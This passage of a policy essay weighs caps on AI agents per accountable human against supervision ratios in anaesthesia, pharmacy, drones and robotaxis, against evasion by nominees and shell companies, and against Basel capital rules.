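A further 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who covered only their operation. The odds of death or a major complication were 15 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 21 per cent) for patients whose anaesthesiologist covered the most operations than for those whose anaesthesiologist covered up to two. This is about seven more deaths or major complications per 1,000 patients.

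The study is observational, so differences the matching missed could explain part of the gap. The true effect could also be larger if hospitals let doctors overlap only the operations that looked easiest. The study's size and use of sign-in times still make it better evidence for a supervision ratio than anything yet available for AI agents.

The results don't justify drawing the line at exactly four. Outcomes were already slightly worse when anaesthesiologists covered between two and three operations, and the study included nobody who covered more than four. A hospital that went from four operations per anaesthesiologist to two would need twice as many anaesthesiologists. If wider coverage caused the difference, the change would prevent those seven bad outcomes per 1,000. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the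 anesthesiologist’s workload* that covering four rooms is possible but that hospitals should reserve it for situations they think are safe. The university's own hospital rarely does it.

A limit of four also depends on having a trained person stay with each patient throughout, notice trouble and call the supervising anaesthesiologist. A person who oversees four AI agents has no such help unless software provides it, so the medical limit can't be applied directly to agents, though the method of studying it can. A firm's logs could record when each agent ran, who was supervising it and how many other agents that person was supervising at the time. A regulator could then compare how often serious faults were missed at different numbers of agents per supervisor.

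### Pharmacists and doctors who sign for others

Pharmacy boards in many American states limit how many technicians a pharmacist may supervise. Florida's board has allowed six for ordinary dispensing and three where the pharmacy prepares sterile medicines, such as injections, because contamination can kill patients. The lower limit works like a risk weight, since each technician in a sterile pharmacy counts twice as much toward the pharmacist's limit.

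An inspector can check a pharmacy's ratio of technicians to pharmacists by counting people, but the ratio does not limit how much work the technicians produce. If it allows six technicians per pharmacist and each prepares 15 prescriptions an hour, the pharmacist has to approve 90 an hour, or one every 40 seconds. A machine that doubled the technicians' speed would leave her 20 seconds for each without changing the ratio. A cap on the number of AI agents would have the same defect, and agents can speed up far more than technicians can.

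Pharmacy chains have pressed states to raise or drop these limits. They argue that technicians are better trained than they used to be and free pharmacists to give vaccinations and advice. Many pharmacists reply that the chains would use a higher ratio to employ fewer pharmacists and would increase the pressure on those who remain.

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, though some states require them to have an agreement with a doctor. In 2013 Texas raised the number of nurse practitioners and physician assistants to whom one doctor may delegate prescribing from four to seven. The law counts full-time equivalents, so one doctor could delegate to 14 people who work half-time, even though 14 people make more kinds of mistakes than seven. It also exempts practices that serve medically underserved populations, where doctors are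 scarcest and each one is likely to be busiest.

The Texas agreements require regular meetings and a review of patients' charts, which can be thorough or take a few minutes. Companies advertise that they will find nurse practitioners a doctor who will sign an agreement for a monthly fee. The doctor may work in another town and never meet the patients. No public register records how much supervision these doctors provide, so nobody knows how many supervise in name only.

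More than half of US states now let nurse practitioners work without a supervising doctor, in some cases after a period of supervised practice. One reason was a shortage of doctors, especially in rural areas. Studies of primary care have also generally found that patients of nurse practitioners do about as well as patients of doctors, which made it hard to defend a requirement that cost money and often involved little contact between doctor and nurse. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission warned that supervision agreements let doctors restrict competition from nurses.

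A cap on AI agents per person would create similar interests. People licensed to answer for agents would earn more if the cap stayed low, while firms would lobby to raise it. The firms would have the better argument if the supervisors mostly signed forms.

### Drones

In the United States, 14 CFR 107.35 bars anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the rule for an applicant who shows that the operation will be safe, and it has done so for light shows in which one pilot controls hundreds of drones. Waivers let the agency raise the limit for particular systems as technology improves, but officials have to judge every application.

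The proposed Part 108 rules would end much of this case-by-case work for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Qualified companies could fly these missions without a specific waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, without making its substance public, according to Harrison (2026), *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. Ryan (2026), *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for the final rule.

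The proposal would assign accountability and direct oversight to different roles. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, an operations supervisor would be responsible for a company's safety and compliance, while flight coordinators would directly oversee the aircraft as needed. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA argues, in a passage quoted by DroneXL (2025), that certification does not suit flights in which the drone does most of what a pilot used to do.

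Accounts of the proposal give no general ratio of drones to coordinators. AirData, a drone software company, says each coordinator could oversee several aircraft at once. SkyTrade, which also serves the drone industry, says a flight would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions called for one. The manufacturer would then help decide how many people a fleet needs. It knows the aircraft best, but it also sells more of them if they need fewer staff. AI developers would have the same conflict of interest if the law let them state how many of their agents one person can oversee.

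The proposal would limit a delivery company with a permit to 100 active drones, and for several other uses the limit would be 25. A company that wanted more would need a certificate, which involves closer scrutiny by the FAA. These limits apply to each company however many people it employs, so they are closer to a cap per firm than per accountable human.

The record-keeping could nevertheless help the FAA set a ratio later. Crowell & Moring note that operators would have to record the time, duration, flight path and personnel of every flight, along with the drone's registration number. An inspector could use those entries to work out the largest number of drones any coordinator had in the air at once, and compare it with accident rates. But when the FAA reopened the proposal for comments in January 2026, it asked about right of way and how aircraft signal their positions, according to Ryan.

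### Driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote staff who help when a car cannot resolve a situation. Waymo (2026), the largest American operator, disclosed that about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person, though the number on the road per person is smaller because some cars are always parked or charging.

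China's transport ministry published a much lower figure in its trial guidance of December 2023. Fully driverless taxis may run without staff on board in designated areas if the city government agrees and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet would need 1,000 people on duty. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so Waymo would have to employ 4,200 people, compared with about 294 to cover its present 70 posts.

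The two numbers may not describe the same job, because Waymo insists that its remote staff do not drive. It told Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that some of them could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but this had happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A company could easily avoid a ratio for safety officers if it can call its staff advisers and leave the decisions to the car. German law instead defines the role by its powers. Since 2021 it has required a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres, but it does not fix how many vehicles that person may supervise.

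Waymo's figures also show why the number of vehicles is a poor measure of workload. With 70 people on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 staff hours a week for more than 400,000 rides, or about 34 rides per staff hour. If half the rides needed a minute of help, each person would be busy for 17 minutes an hour and could manage more cars, but 70 people would not be enough if every ride needed three minutes.

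Staffing that is adequate on average can also fall short when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that staff replied late, and the stationary cars added to the congestion. AI agents that share a model or a database could also fail at the same time, so a regulator would have to test whether a ratio of agents to supervisors works in the worst hour as well as an ordinary one.

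The United States appears to have no federal ratio of autonomous vehicles to remote staff. Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, and his office (2026) reports that the answers revealed a patchwork of safety practices and a "stunning lack of transparency". He argues in his report that standards for remote staff should depend on a vehicle's autonomy, with much stricter safeguards where nobody sits behind the wheel. He has asked federal safety officials to investigate. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that some of the staff work overseas. That would make it harder for an American court to reach them if the law treated them as accountable humans.

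### What makes a ratio checkable

It is easy to tell one patient, drone or taxi from another, and people outside the supervisor's control often keep records of them. The surgeon and ward staff also know when an operation took place, so an anaesthesiologist who recorded a shorter one would contradict them. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to these outside records is a model provider's log of the agents it hosts. A firm that runs its own agents would write all the records itself, leaving no outside record to check them against.

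Duties tied to particular moments are easier to check than a general duty to supervise. A law could require the accountable human to approve each agent's plan, to be signed in whenever an agent takes a listed high-risk step, such as deleting a database, and to inspect the result. If the log showed two such steps in the same minute on different projects, an inspector could tell from the log alone that she could not have attended to both. The number of agents she could supervise would then depend on how often they took such steps, just as an anaesthesiologist's limit depends on how often patients go under and wake up. The Texas agreements don't tie supervision to particular moments in this way, because a doctor can review the charts weeks after the patients were treated.

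Medicare can enforce its limit cheaply because it pays the bill. A government could do the same when it buys AI services, paying full price only for work done within a set supervision ratio and much less for work above it. This would not reach firms with no public contracts, so AI providers would have to enforce the limit on those firms by refusing their requests.

O'Connor and Donegan both worked for the organisations they accused, and the law gave them a share of any money the government recovered. A hospital cannot easily hide a doctor's absence from the nurses in the room, but a firm with two employees and 200 agents may have nobody who both could notice a supervisor's absence and would gain by reporting it.

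## Evasion through shell companies, borrowed names and split accounts

A firm that neglects supervision may still report its agents and people accurately, but other firms will make their figures misleading. They can split one operation among several companies, pay nominees to appear as accountable humans, or spread their agents over many accounts so that nobody sees the total.

In the rule N ≤ k × H, nominees inflate H and split accounts hide part of N. Dividing a firm into several companies doesn't by itself raise the limit. If a firm with ten accountable humans and a k of 10 splits into ten companies with one human each, every company may run ten agents and the total is still 100. Splitting raises the limit only where the law leaves a gap. If nobody checks whether the same person appears at several companies, each of the ten can list all ten people, and the limit rises to 1,000 agents.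 If the law exempts anyone with ten agents or fewer, 100 small companies can run 1,000 agents with no accountable human. Splitting can also leave accident victims with a claim against a company that owns nothing.

A register that counts each person once would deal with shared names. Legislators could also restrict the small-user exemption to private individuals, and compulsory insurance would help with shell companies. Nominees are harder to catch with a register, because they are real people and may each appear in it only once.

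Company directorships show how readily some people will lend their names. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with fewer than 600 inhabitants, hired themselves out as directors of companies they did not run. Andrew Edwards's 1998 review of the islands' financial regulation estimated that they held about 15,000 directorships, and that three residents had at least 1,600 each. A register of accountable humans would immediately expose those three, but it would not flag ninety strangers who had each signed for one firm.

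### How large a fine would have to be

In this example, with invented figures, a firm has ten accountable humans and the limit k is 10 agents per human, so it may run 100 agents. It wants to run 1,000, which requires 90 more names. It finds 90 nominees who will sign for $5,000 a year each, or $450,000 in total. The 900 extra agents bring in $20,000 a year each, or $18 million in total, so the firm gains $17.55 million a year by cheating.

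Write G for that gain, p for the chance that the regulator catches the firm during the year, and F for the fine. If the firm cares only about its average profit, the fine deters it when p × F is greater than G, that is, when

F > G / p.

At a 5 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $351 million. Better detection brings it down quickly:

| Chance of detection in a year | Fine must exceed |
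|---|---|
| 5% | $351 million |
| 10% | $175.5 million |
| 25% | $70.2 million |
| 50% | $35.1 million |
| 90% | $19.5 million |

Legislators can set any of these fines, but a firm can't pay more than it has. If this firm could raise $30 million at most, no fine would deter it unless the chance of detection was above 58.5 per cent. Confiscating the year's $18 million as well hardly helps when detection is rare. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, it lowers the necessary fine only to $333 million.

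A lawful alternative reduces the temptation more. If the firm can hire 90 real supervisors at $100,000 each, it pays $9 million and still makes $9 million from the extra agents. Cheating then earns it only $8.55 million more than complying, so with a 5 per cent chance of being fined, a fine above $171 million is enough to deter it. A shortage of qualified supervisors would remove this alternative and make fraud more attractive.

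Legislators could also punish the nominees. If each faced a 5 per cent chance of a $200,000 penalty, a nominee who understood the risk would want at least $10,000 a year to sign. That would double the firm's costs to $900,000, still far less than its $18 million gain. Nominees would have to charge $200,000 each to use up the whole gain.

Rewarding nominees who report the firm looks more promising, because a fraud that needs 90 people has 90 possible informers. If each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The fine then only has to exceed about $29.5 million. A reward of a tenth of that would give an informer nearly $3 million, compared with the $5,000 the firm pays them. But nominees may stay silent because they are liable themselves, so the law would have to offer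 leniency to those who report. Nominees who live abroad or never understood what they signed are less likely to report.

### Ticket limits and hired names

American ticket sellers already enforce per-person limits against professional evaders. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to bypass the technical controls that sellers use to limit how many tickets one person can buy. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act.

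In July 2026 the agency sued Elite Events, a ticket broker in Georgia, and its two owners. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company exceeded the limit at more than 2,400 events and bought 86,869 tickets for them. The company allegedly recruited hundreds of buyers, many of them overseas, and bought through accounts in their names or in invented ones. It had the passwords, chose the tickets and told the buyers when to buy. Its advertisements offered $100 to $300 for an average week. At $100 a week, a recruit would earn about $5,200 a year, close to the nominee's fee in the example above, although these recruits also bought the tickets.

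The sellers looked for accounts that shared a name, payment card, email address, phone number or internet address, and Elite Events gave its buyers ways to vary these details. For one Metallica concert with a limit of six tickets, the FTC says Elite Events used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets, an average of 3.7 per account. In a separate case, which it lists as pending, the FTC alleges that the broker Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert, an average of 5.6 per account under the same limit. Most of those accounts could have looked compliant individually. A model provider that checks each account against an allowance would have the same difficulty.

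Elite Events made more than $3.5 million reselling tickets for those events. The proposed settlement sets a penalty of more than $10.7 million but would require only $300,000, less than a tenth of the alleged profit, because the defendants cannot pay the rest. In the first BOTS Act cases, in 2021, the FTC likewise obtained judgments of more than $31 million against three brokers but collected only $3.7 million. Such penalties are unlikely to deter larger operators. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports a federal suit in October against REPS & Co., which allegedly made at least $120.8 million from high-demand shows since 2022.

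The settlement also bars the owners of Elite Events from using several accounts or paying for tickets in anyone else's name. A similar order could bar a firm caught using nominees from counting anyone as an accountable human unless the regulator had interviewed them. Such an order might matter more than a fine the firm could not pay.

Ticket sales also show what can happen when the company enforcing a limit profits from those who break it. The FTC and seven states allege that Ticketmaster knew brokers were exceeding its limits and made money when they resold the tickets on its platform. An internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts, and in 2021 the company allegedly decided against outside identity checks because they were "too effective". In September 2026 a judge ruled that Ticketmaster must face the suit (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale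 Lawsuit Judge Rules*).

Model providers would have a similar conflict of interest, because they earn as much from a nominee's tokens as from anyone else's. A cap that relied on them would need outside audits and penalties for providers that ignored obvious links between accounts.

### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

People already use false accounts on a large scale to reach AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers allegedly bought it from resellers that ran networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers'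 requests with those of unrelated customers.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which need not look suspicious. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. IP addresses and other request metadata linked accounts to particular developers, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic also looks for large groups of accounts that send variations of one prompt.

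Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but closing accounts did not stop the resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. Anthropic has since tightened checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters exploited most, such as education and start-up accounts. This information comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three developers and gives no estimate of how many fraudulent accounts went unnoticed.

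A cap could make replacement accounts much more expensive by requiring an accountable human for each. At $5,000 per nominee, 20,000 accounts would cost $100 million. If the registry accepted credentials bought for $30 each, the price once reported for a World credential, the same accounts would cost $600,000. The cost of evasion would therefore depend heavily on how strictly the registry checked people. Detection might also be harder than it was for Anthropic, because a firm evading a cap could give its agents varied, ordinary work and would have no reason to send the same prompt thousands of times.

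### India's limit on SIM cards

India has enforced a per-person limit across competing companies for longer and on a much larger scale. Under instructions from 2012, an individual may have at most nine mobile connections across all operators, or six in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the north-east. Customers declare the connections they already have when they apply for another. An operator that sees only its own records can't verify the declaration, just as a model provider can't see the agents a customer runs with other providers.

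The government now pools the operators' records. According to The Hindu, a system called ASTR groups subscribers' photographs by facial similarity. It then compares names and documents, allowing for small differences in spelling, to find people who have registered under several identities or have too many connections under one.

The Department of Telecommunications' *Instructions for reverification of existing mobile connections* (2026) moved this check closer to the sale. Since August, the department has circulated a photograph of each person who has reached the limit, and operators must use these photographs to refuse those people further connections. At first, operators could check the day after enrolment and suspend any excess connection, but by 30 November 2026 they had to build the check into activation.

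In August 2024, a minister told Parliament that about 1.6 million people held 19.2 million connections, an average of 12 each. Operators had disconnected 6.6 million to bring these people within the limit, according to Rediff's *Telcos Disconnect 73 Lakh Mobile Connections* (2024). By November 2025, operators had disconnected a total of 18.2 million connections for exceeding the limit, according to the Press Information Bureau's *2025 Year End Review for Department of Telecommunications* (2025). They disconnected another 8.6 million after ASTR flagged them and their holders failed a new identity check.

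India's experience is the best evidence that a government can add up one person's use of competing services and enforce a limit on it. However, 14 years passed between the original instructions and the deadline for checking the limit when a SIM card is activated. The department's timetable also allows four days for a new activation to appear in the grouped records. Disconnecting a SIM card late still has an effect because the card lasts for years, but a swarm of agents could finish its work in an afternoon.

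Face matching also identifies only the person who registered a connection. MediaNama (2023) notes that Delhi police arrested three people who, despite the government's checks, had acquired 18 SIM cards from a fourth person. Matching software would find no duplicates among ninety nominees, since each would present a different face.

### Registers of owners

To find out whether several companies belong to the same operation, a regulator needs to know their beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control them. The United States began to build a register of these owners under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Supporters of the Act argued that it would help the authorities uncover the abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership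 reporting under final rule*.

In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting American companies from reporting their beneficial owners, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The bureau will also delete what US persons had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The final rule took effect on 14 August (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). Only companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in the United States must still report (Aschettino, *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*).

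An American regulator that suspected a hundred domestic companies of sharing an owner could not check this in FinCEN's register. A law creating a cap could require firms to disclose their owners when they register their agents. This would affect far fewer businesses than the Corporate Transparency Act originally did, because most businesses covered by that Act do not run large groups of agents.

Disclosure helps only if the information is true. Since 2016, British companies have had to name the people with significant control over them, usually those with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes. The United Kingdom began requiring identity checks for these people in November 2025. The checks can expose an invented owner, but a nominee shareholder with a real passport will pass. Owners can also stay below the threshold. If five relatives each hold 20 per cent of a company and four vote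 as the fifth tells them to, none reaches 25 per cent, and the register is accurate only if somebody admits to the arrangement.

### Adding companies together

Once a regulator knows who owns what, it needs an aggregation rule, which says when to treat several companies as one. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has a detailed one for its limits on how large a position a trader may hold in contracts for goods such as wheat. Under 17 CFR 150.4, a trader must add to its own positions those of any account whose trading it controls, or in which it holds a stake of 10 per cent or more. People who trade under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as one trader.

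Owners can get an exemption for a company that trades independently. The company must develop its own trading system, keep its decisions from the owner and have separate staff make them. But someone who controls several accounts with substantially identical strategies must add them together even if an exemption would otherwise apply. A cap on agents could adopt both rules, treating companies as separate if different people direct their agents, and as one if they run copies of the same agents for the same owner.

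Anthropic uses a higher threshold when it decides whom to serve. Since September 2025 its terms have excluded any customer, wherever located, if companies from unsupported regions such as China directly or indirectly own more than 50 per cent of it. This test is easier to administer than the CFTC's, but a customer could pass it even if such a company owned 49 per cent and controlled it by contract. "Indirectly" also needs a definition. If one company owns 60 per cent of a second, which owns 60 per cent of a third, multiplying the stakes gives the first only 36 per cent of the third, although it can outvote the other owners at both stages. The resellers avoided the ownership test by opening accounts with false details.

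If a parent company runs 50 agents, a subsidiary of which it owns 60 per cent runs 40, and a company in which it holds 12 per cent runs 30, the parent's total is 120 under the 10 per cent test and 90 under the majority test. The 10 per cent test can also count the same agents repeatedly. If eight investors each held 12 per cent of the third company, all eight would have to include its 30 agents. Repeated counting is tolerable in a market where the aim is to limit each trader's influence, but it works badly for accountability because every agent should count towards one party's total.

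### Tests of actual control

Because ownership figures do not show who runs a company's agents, a regulator could ask who pays for the tokens, who writes the instructions, who can stop the agents and who keeps the profit. Asking these questions would have exposed Elite Events' recruits, whose names were on accounts that somebody else could operate. British company law similarly recognises a "shadow director", a person whose instructions a company's directors usually follow.

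Random checks on the accountable humans would be cheap. In the invented example, 90 of the firm's 100 listed people are nominees, so an inspector who phones one of the 100 at random has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a nominee. She could ask what the agents are doing and tell the person to halt them. If half the nominees gave themselves away, one call a year to each firm would have a 45 per cent chance of detecting the evasion, and the fine would need to exceed $39 million instead of $351 million.

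The calls work less well against a smaller fraud. If only ten of the 100 were nominees, one call would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching a nominee and a 5 per cent chance of exposing the firm. Firms would also coach their nominees. A nominee who has learned to describe the agents and halt them has the knowledge and access that the law requires, but may still never look at the agents' work.

### What aggregation costs honest groups

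A company may have hundreds of subsidiaries because of tax, local licences or takeovers. Under a fixed limit, such as the CFTC's, counting them together can force the group to cut back. A cap per accountable human is less likely to do so, because the regulator adds up the people as well as the agents. If the three companies in the example have five, four and three accountable humans and k is 10, each complies by itself, and so does the group, with 120 agents and 12 people. An honest group loses no agents unless it has counted someone twice or relied on an exemption for small firms.

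Adding up supervisors across a corporate group could even help a dishonest group evade the limit. A retail subsidiary with 100 spare supervisors could appear to cover 1,000 agents at a trading subsidiary that had no supervisors. The law should therefore require each company to comply separately, and regulators should use the group's totals to find people counted more than once and to apply any absolute limit on compute.

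The main burden would be paperwork. If each of 400 subsidiaries spent five hours a month on its return, the group would need almost 12 full-time employees for the returns alone. A single return from the parent, covering only the subsidiaries that run agents, would take much less work. Minority investors would have a worse problem under a 10 per cent threshold. A fund that owns a tenth of each of two competitors usually has no right to know how many agents either one runs, and competition law may discourage the companies from telling the fund.

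Legislators would also have to distinguish a company's agents from those its employees use for themselves. According to Relix, Key Investment Group objects that the FTC wants to apply ticket limits per company rather than per individual, which the firm says would put "nearly every Fortune 500 company" in breach. The firm has an obvious interest in this argument, but a large employer's staff could easily buy more than six tickets to the same concert for themselves. An employee's shopping assistant at home should likewise not count towards her employer's limit, but any agent she lets the company run under her personal allowance should. An inspector could tell the two apart by asking who directs the agent and who benefits from it.

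### Relocation abroad

A firm can avoid the cap without deceiving anyone by moving its agents to a country that has no cap. The move may be legal, in which case the firm risks no fine. In the invented example, honest compliance costs $9 million a year for 90 supervisors. If the firm could run the agents abroad for an extra $2 million, it would save $7 million by leaving. With a k of 50, it would need only ten more supervisors, costing $1 million, so staying would be cheaper. A low cap therefore encourages relocation, just as it encourages fraud.

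The law could count the agents of foreign subsidiaries towards the domestic parent's limit, but the group might respond by moving the parent abroad too. Alternatively, the law could apply to any agent that deals with people or businesses in the country, wherever it runs. Domestic banks and online platforms would then refuse unregistered agents, as under the AULA framework. This would work for agents that shop, trade or negotiate, but not for those that write software or analyse data abroad, because the customer receives only the finished product.

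Accountable humans may also live abroad while their agents work in the country that sets the limit. Many of Elite Events' buyers, for example, were in countries such as Egypt and the Philippines. A government could keep accountable humans within reach of its courts by requiring them to live in the country or post a bond there. A residence requirement would exclude some competent supervisors and raise firms' wage costs, but a bond would at least leave money that a court could reach.

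How much relocation matters depends on which country imposes the cap. The United States could require its model providers and cloud companies to apply the cap to customers worldwide, so a firm that moved abroad would have to give up the strongest American models or find a reseller willing to break the rules. A small country without major providers could not do this, so its firms could keep using the same models from an office across the border.

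## What bank capital rules show about enforcing a ratio

Since an international agreement in 1988, bank regulators have enforced a capital ratio across borders on firms with good reasons to evade it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes the standards, and each country must then put them into its own law. The current version, Basel III, followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009, in which banks that had met the earlier ratios failed or needed rescue.

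### How a capital ratio works

A bank's capital, or own funds, is roughly the money that belongs to its owners rather than to its depositors and other lenders. Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million, funded by $60 million from shareholders and $940 million of deposits and other debt. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the shareholders' stake falls to $50 million and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay $70 million, the bank can no longer pay everything it owes.

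Some assets are more likely to lose value than others, so regulators multiply each by a risk weight before comparing the total with the bank's capital. With simplified weights, the example looks like this:

| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 300 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Business loans | 300 | 100% | 300 |
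| Total | 1,000 | | 500 |

The capital adequacy ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, here 60 / 500 = 12 per cent.

Basel III sets three minimum capital requirements, each a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Common equity, which is mostly shares and retained profits, must be at least 4.5 per cent. Tier 1 capital, which adds certain securities that can absorb losses while the bank is still operating, must be at least 6 per cent. Total capital, which also includes some long-term debt that absorbs losses if the bank fails, must be at least 8 per cent. A buffer of 2.5 per cent in common equity is added to each minimum, so a bank normally needs total capital of 10.5 per cent, and the largest banks need more.

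A bank that dips into its buffer can stay open, but it has to retain part of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends or bonuses. If the example bank lost $10 million on business loans, its ratio would fall to 50 / 490, or 10.2 per cent, and it would have to retain at least 40 per cent of its earnings. That share would rise to 100 per cent if the losses grew. A cap on agents could also tighten in steps, for example by barring a firm slightly over its limit from starting new agents before making it shut any down.

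### Accountable humans in the place of capital

Write C for a bank's capital, W for its risk-weighted assets and r for the minimum ratio. The rule is then

C / W ≥ r, or equally W ≤ C / r.

The second form matches the cap on agents, N ≤ k × H, with 1/r in the place of k. At a minimum of 8 per cent, each dollar of capital supports up to $12.50 of risk-weighted assets. With a k of 10, each accountable human supports up to ten units of agents. The other parts of the two rules correspond as follows:

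| Bank capital rules | Cap on agents |
|---|---|
| Capital | Accountable humans |
| Assets | Agents |
| Risk weight of an asset | A weight that rises with what an agent can do |
| Leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights | A second limit on the plain number of agents |
| Consolidated accounts | One total for all the agents whose risks a firm bears |
| Averages over a reporting period | Logs of the agents running at every moment |

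### Banks that set their own risk weights

Under the standardised approach, regulators set the weights, but they let many large banks use their own models instead. These models estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. A lower estimate means a lower weight. If the example bank's model cut the weight of its mortgages from 50 to 20 per cent, its risk-weighted assets would fall from $500 million to $380 million, and its capital ratio would rise from 12 to 15.8 per cent without any new capital.

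In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how banks used this freedom. The trade site DerivSource reported that the committee had supervisory data from more than 100 major banks. For a benchmarking exercise, 32 international banks also supplied data on governments, banks and companies. Many of these 32 had lent to the same borrowers, so the committee could see how differently they judged the same risk.

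Up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. The rest came from differences in how banks and their supervisors applied the rules. The Basel Committee then calculated how a 10 per cent capital ratio would change if each bank used the group's median estimates. The ratio moved by no more than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, but by as much as two points, up or down, for some others. Two banks that both reported 10 per cent could therefore have had 8 and 12 per cent on a common measure. The committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) extended the work and described the earlier finding as "considerable variation".

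Honest analysts can disagree about a borrower, so variation alone does not prove that banks manipulated their models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, provides better evidence of manipulation by comparing German banks' estimates with what happened to the loans. Loans made under banks' own models had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the risk their regulatory estimates left out.

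Basel III's answer is an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. Regnology's *Basel III finalization* gives the formula, in which the bank must use the larger of two totals:

W = max(W from its own models, 72.5% × W from the standardised approach).

If the example bank also cut the weight of its business loans to 60 per cent, its own total would be $260 million and its ratio 23.1 per cent. The floor would raise the total to $362.5 million and lower the ratio to 16.6 per cent. A bank therefore cannot use its models to report a ratio more than about 1.38 times its ratio under the standard weights.

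The final reforms also restrict the models themselves. According to the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, some assets "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly", including those that rarely default. The problem is worse for AI agents. A firm whose agents have never deleted a customer database has almost no data to estimate how often they will, and it gains from assuming they never will. A regulator should therefore set the weights for agents itself, at least until there is a record of accidents.

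If firms were allowed to propose weights, the regulator could cheaply copy the 2013 exercise. It could send 30 firms the same descriptions of 50 agents, including their permissions and tasks, and ask each firm what weight it would assign to each agent. It could then inspect the firms whose weights were unusually low.

### The leverage ratio

Risk weights can be wrong even when nobody games them. Under the first Basel agreements, regulators gave a weight of zero to the bonds of most rich countries' governments, including Greece's, so banks needed no capital for them. In 2012, private investors in Greek bonds lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

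Basel III therefore adds a leverage ratio, which is Tier 1 capital divided by all the bank's exposures, without risk weights. The minimum is 3 per cent, and the largest banks need more. The example bank's ratio is 60 / 1,000, or 6 per cent. A safe bond counts the same as a risky loan, so the ratio is a crude measure of risk, but a bank cannot improve it by changing its risk models.

A simple ratio encourages risk-taking when it is the tightest limit a bank faces. If each additional $100 million of assets requires $3 million of capital however risky the assets are, the bank has reason to choose those that earn the most, which are usually the riskier ones. American regulators relaxed the leverage requirements of the largest banks in November 2025. Paul Hastings' *PH FedACTion* (2025) describes the aim as reducing disincentives to engage in lower-risk activities, which include trading in US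 government bonds.

A plain limit on the number of agents would have the same effect. A firm allowed 20 agents of any kind will not use one of those places for an assistant that proofreads memos when it could run one that signs contracts. The plain limit should therefore be loose enough that most firms reach the weighted limit first, and should stop only those that have found a way to get around the weights.

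Small firms might prefer a simple ratio because it saves paperwork. In the United States, a qualifying community bank can skip the risk-weighted calculation if it holds a higher leverage ratio. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Final rule to modify the community bank leverage ratio* (2026) lowered that ratio from 9 to 8 per cent. It also extended the time a bank may stay in the scheme without meeting all its conditions, from two quarters to four. A small firm could likewise accept a strict limit of, say, five agents per person and avoid having to classify its agents by risk. It would also need a grace period, because a firm with two accountable humans would have its limit halved overnight if one suddenly resigned, but a year would be far too long to leave agents unsupervised.

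### Vehicles that moved assets off the books

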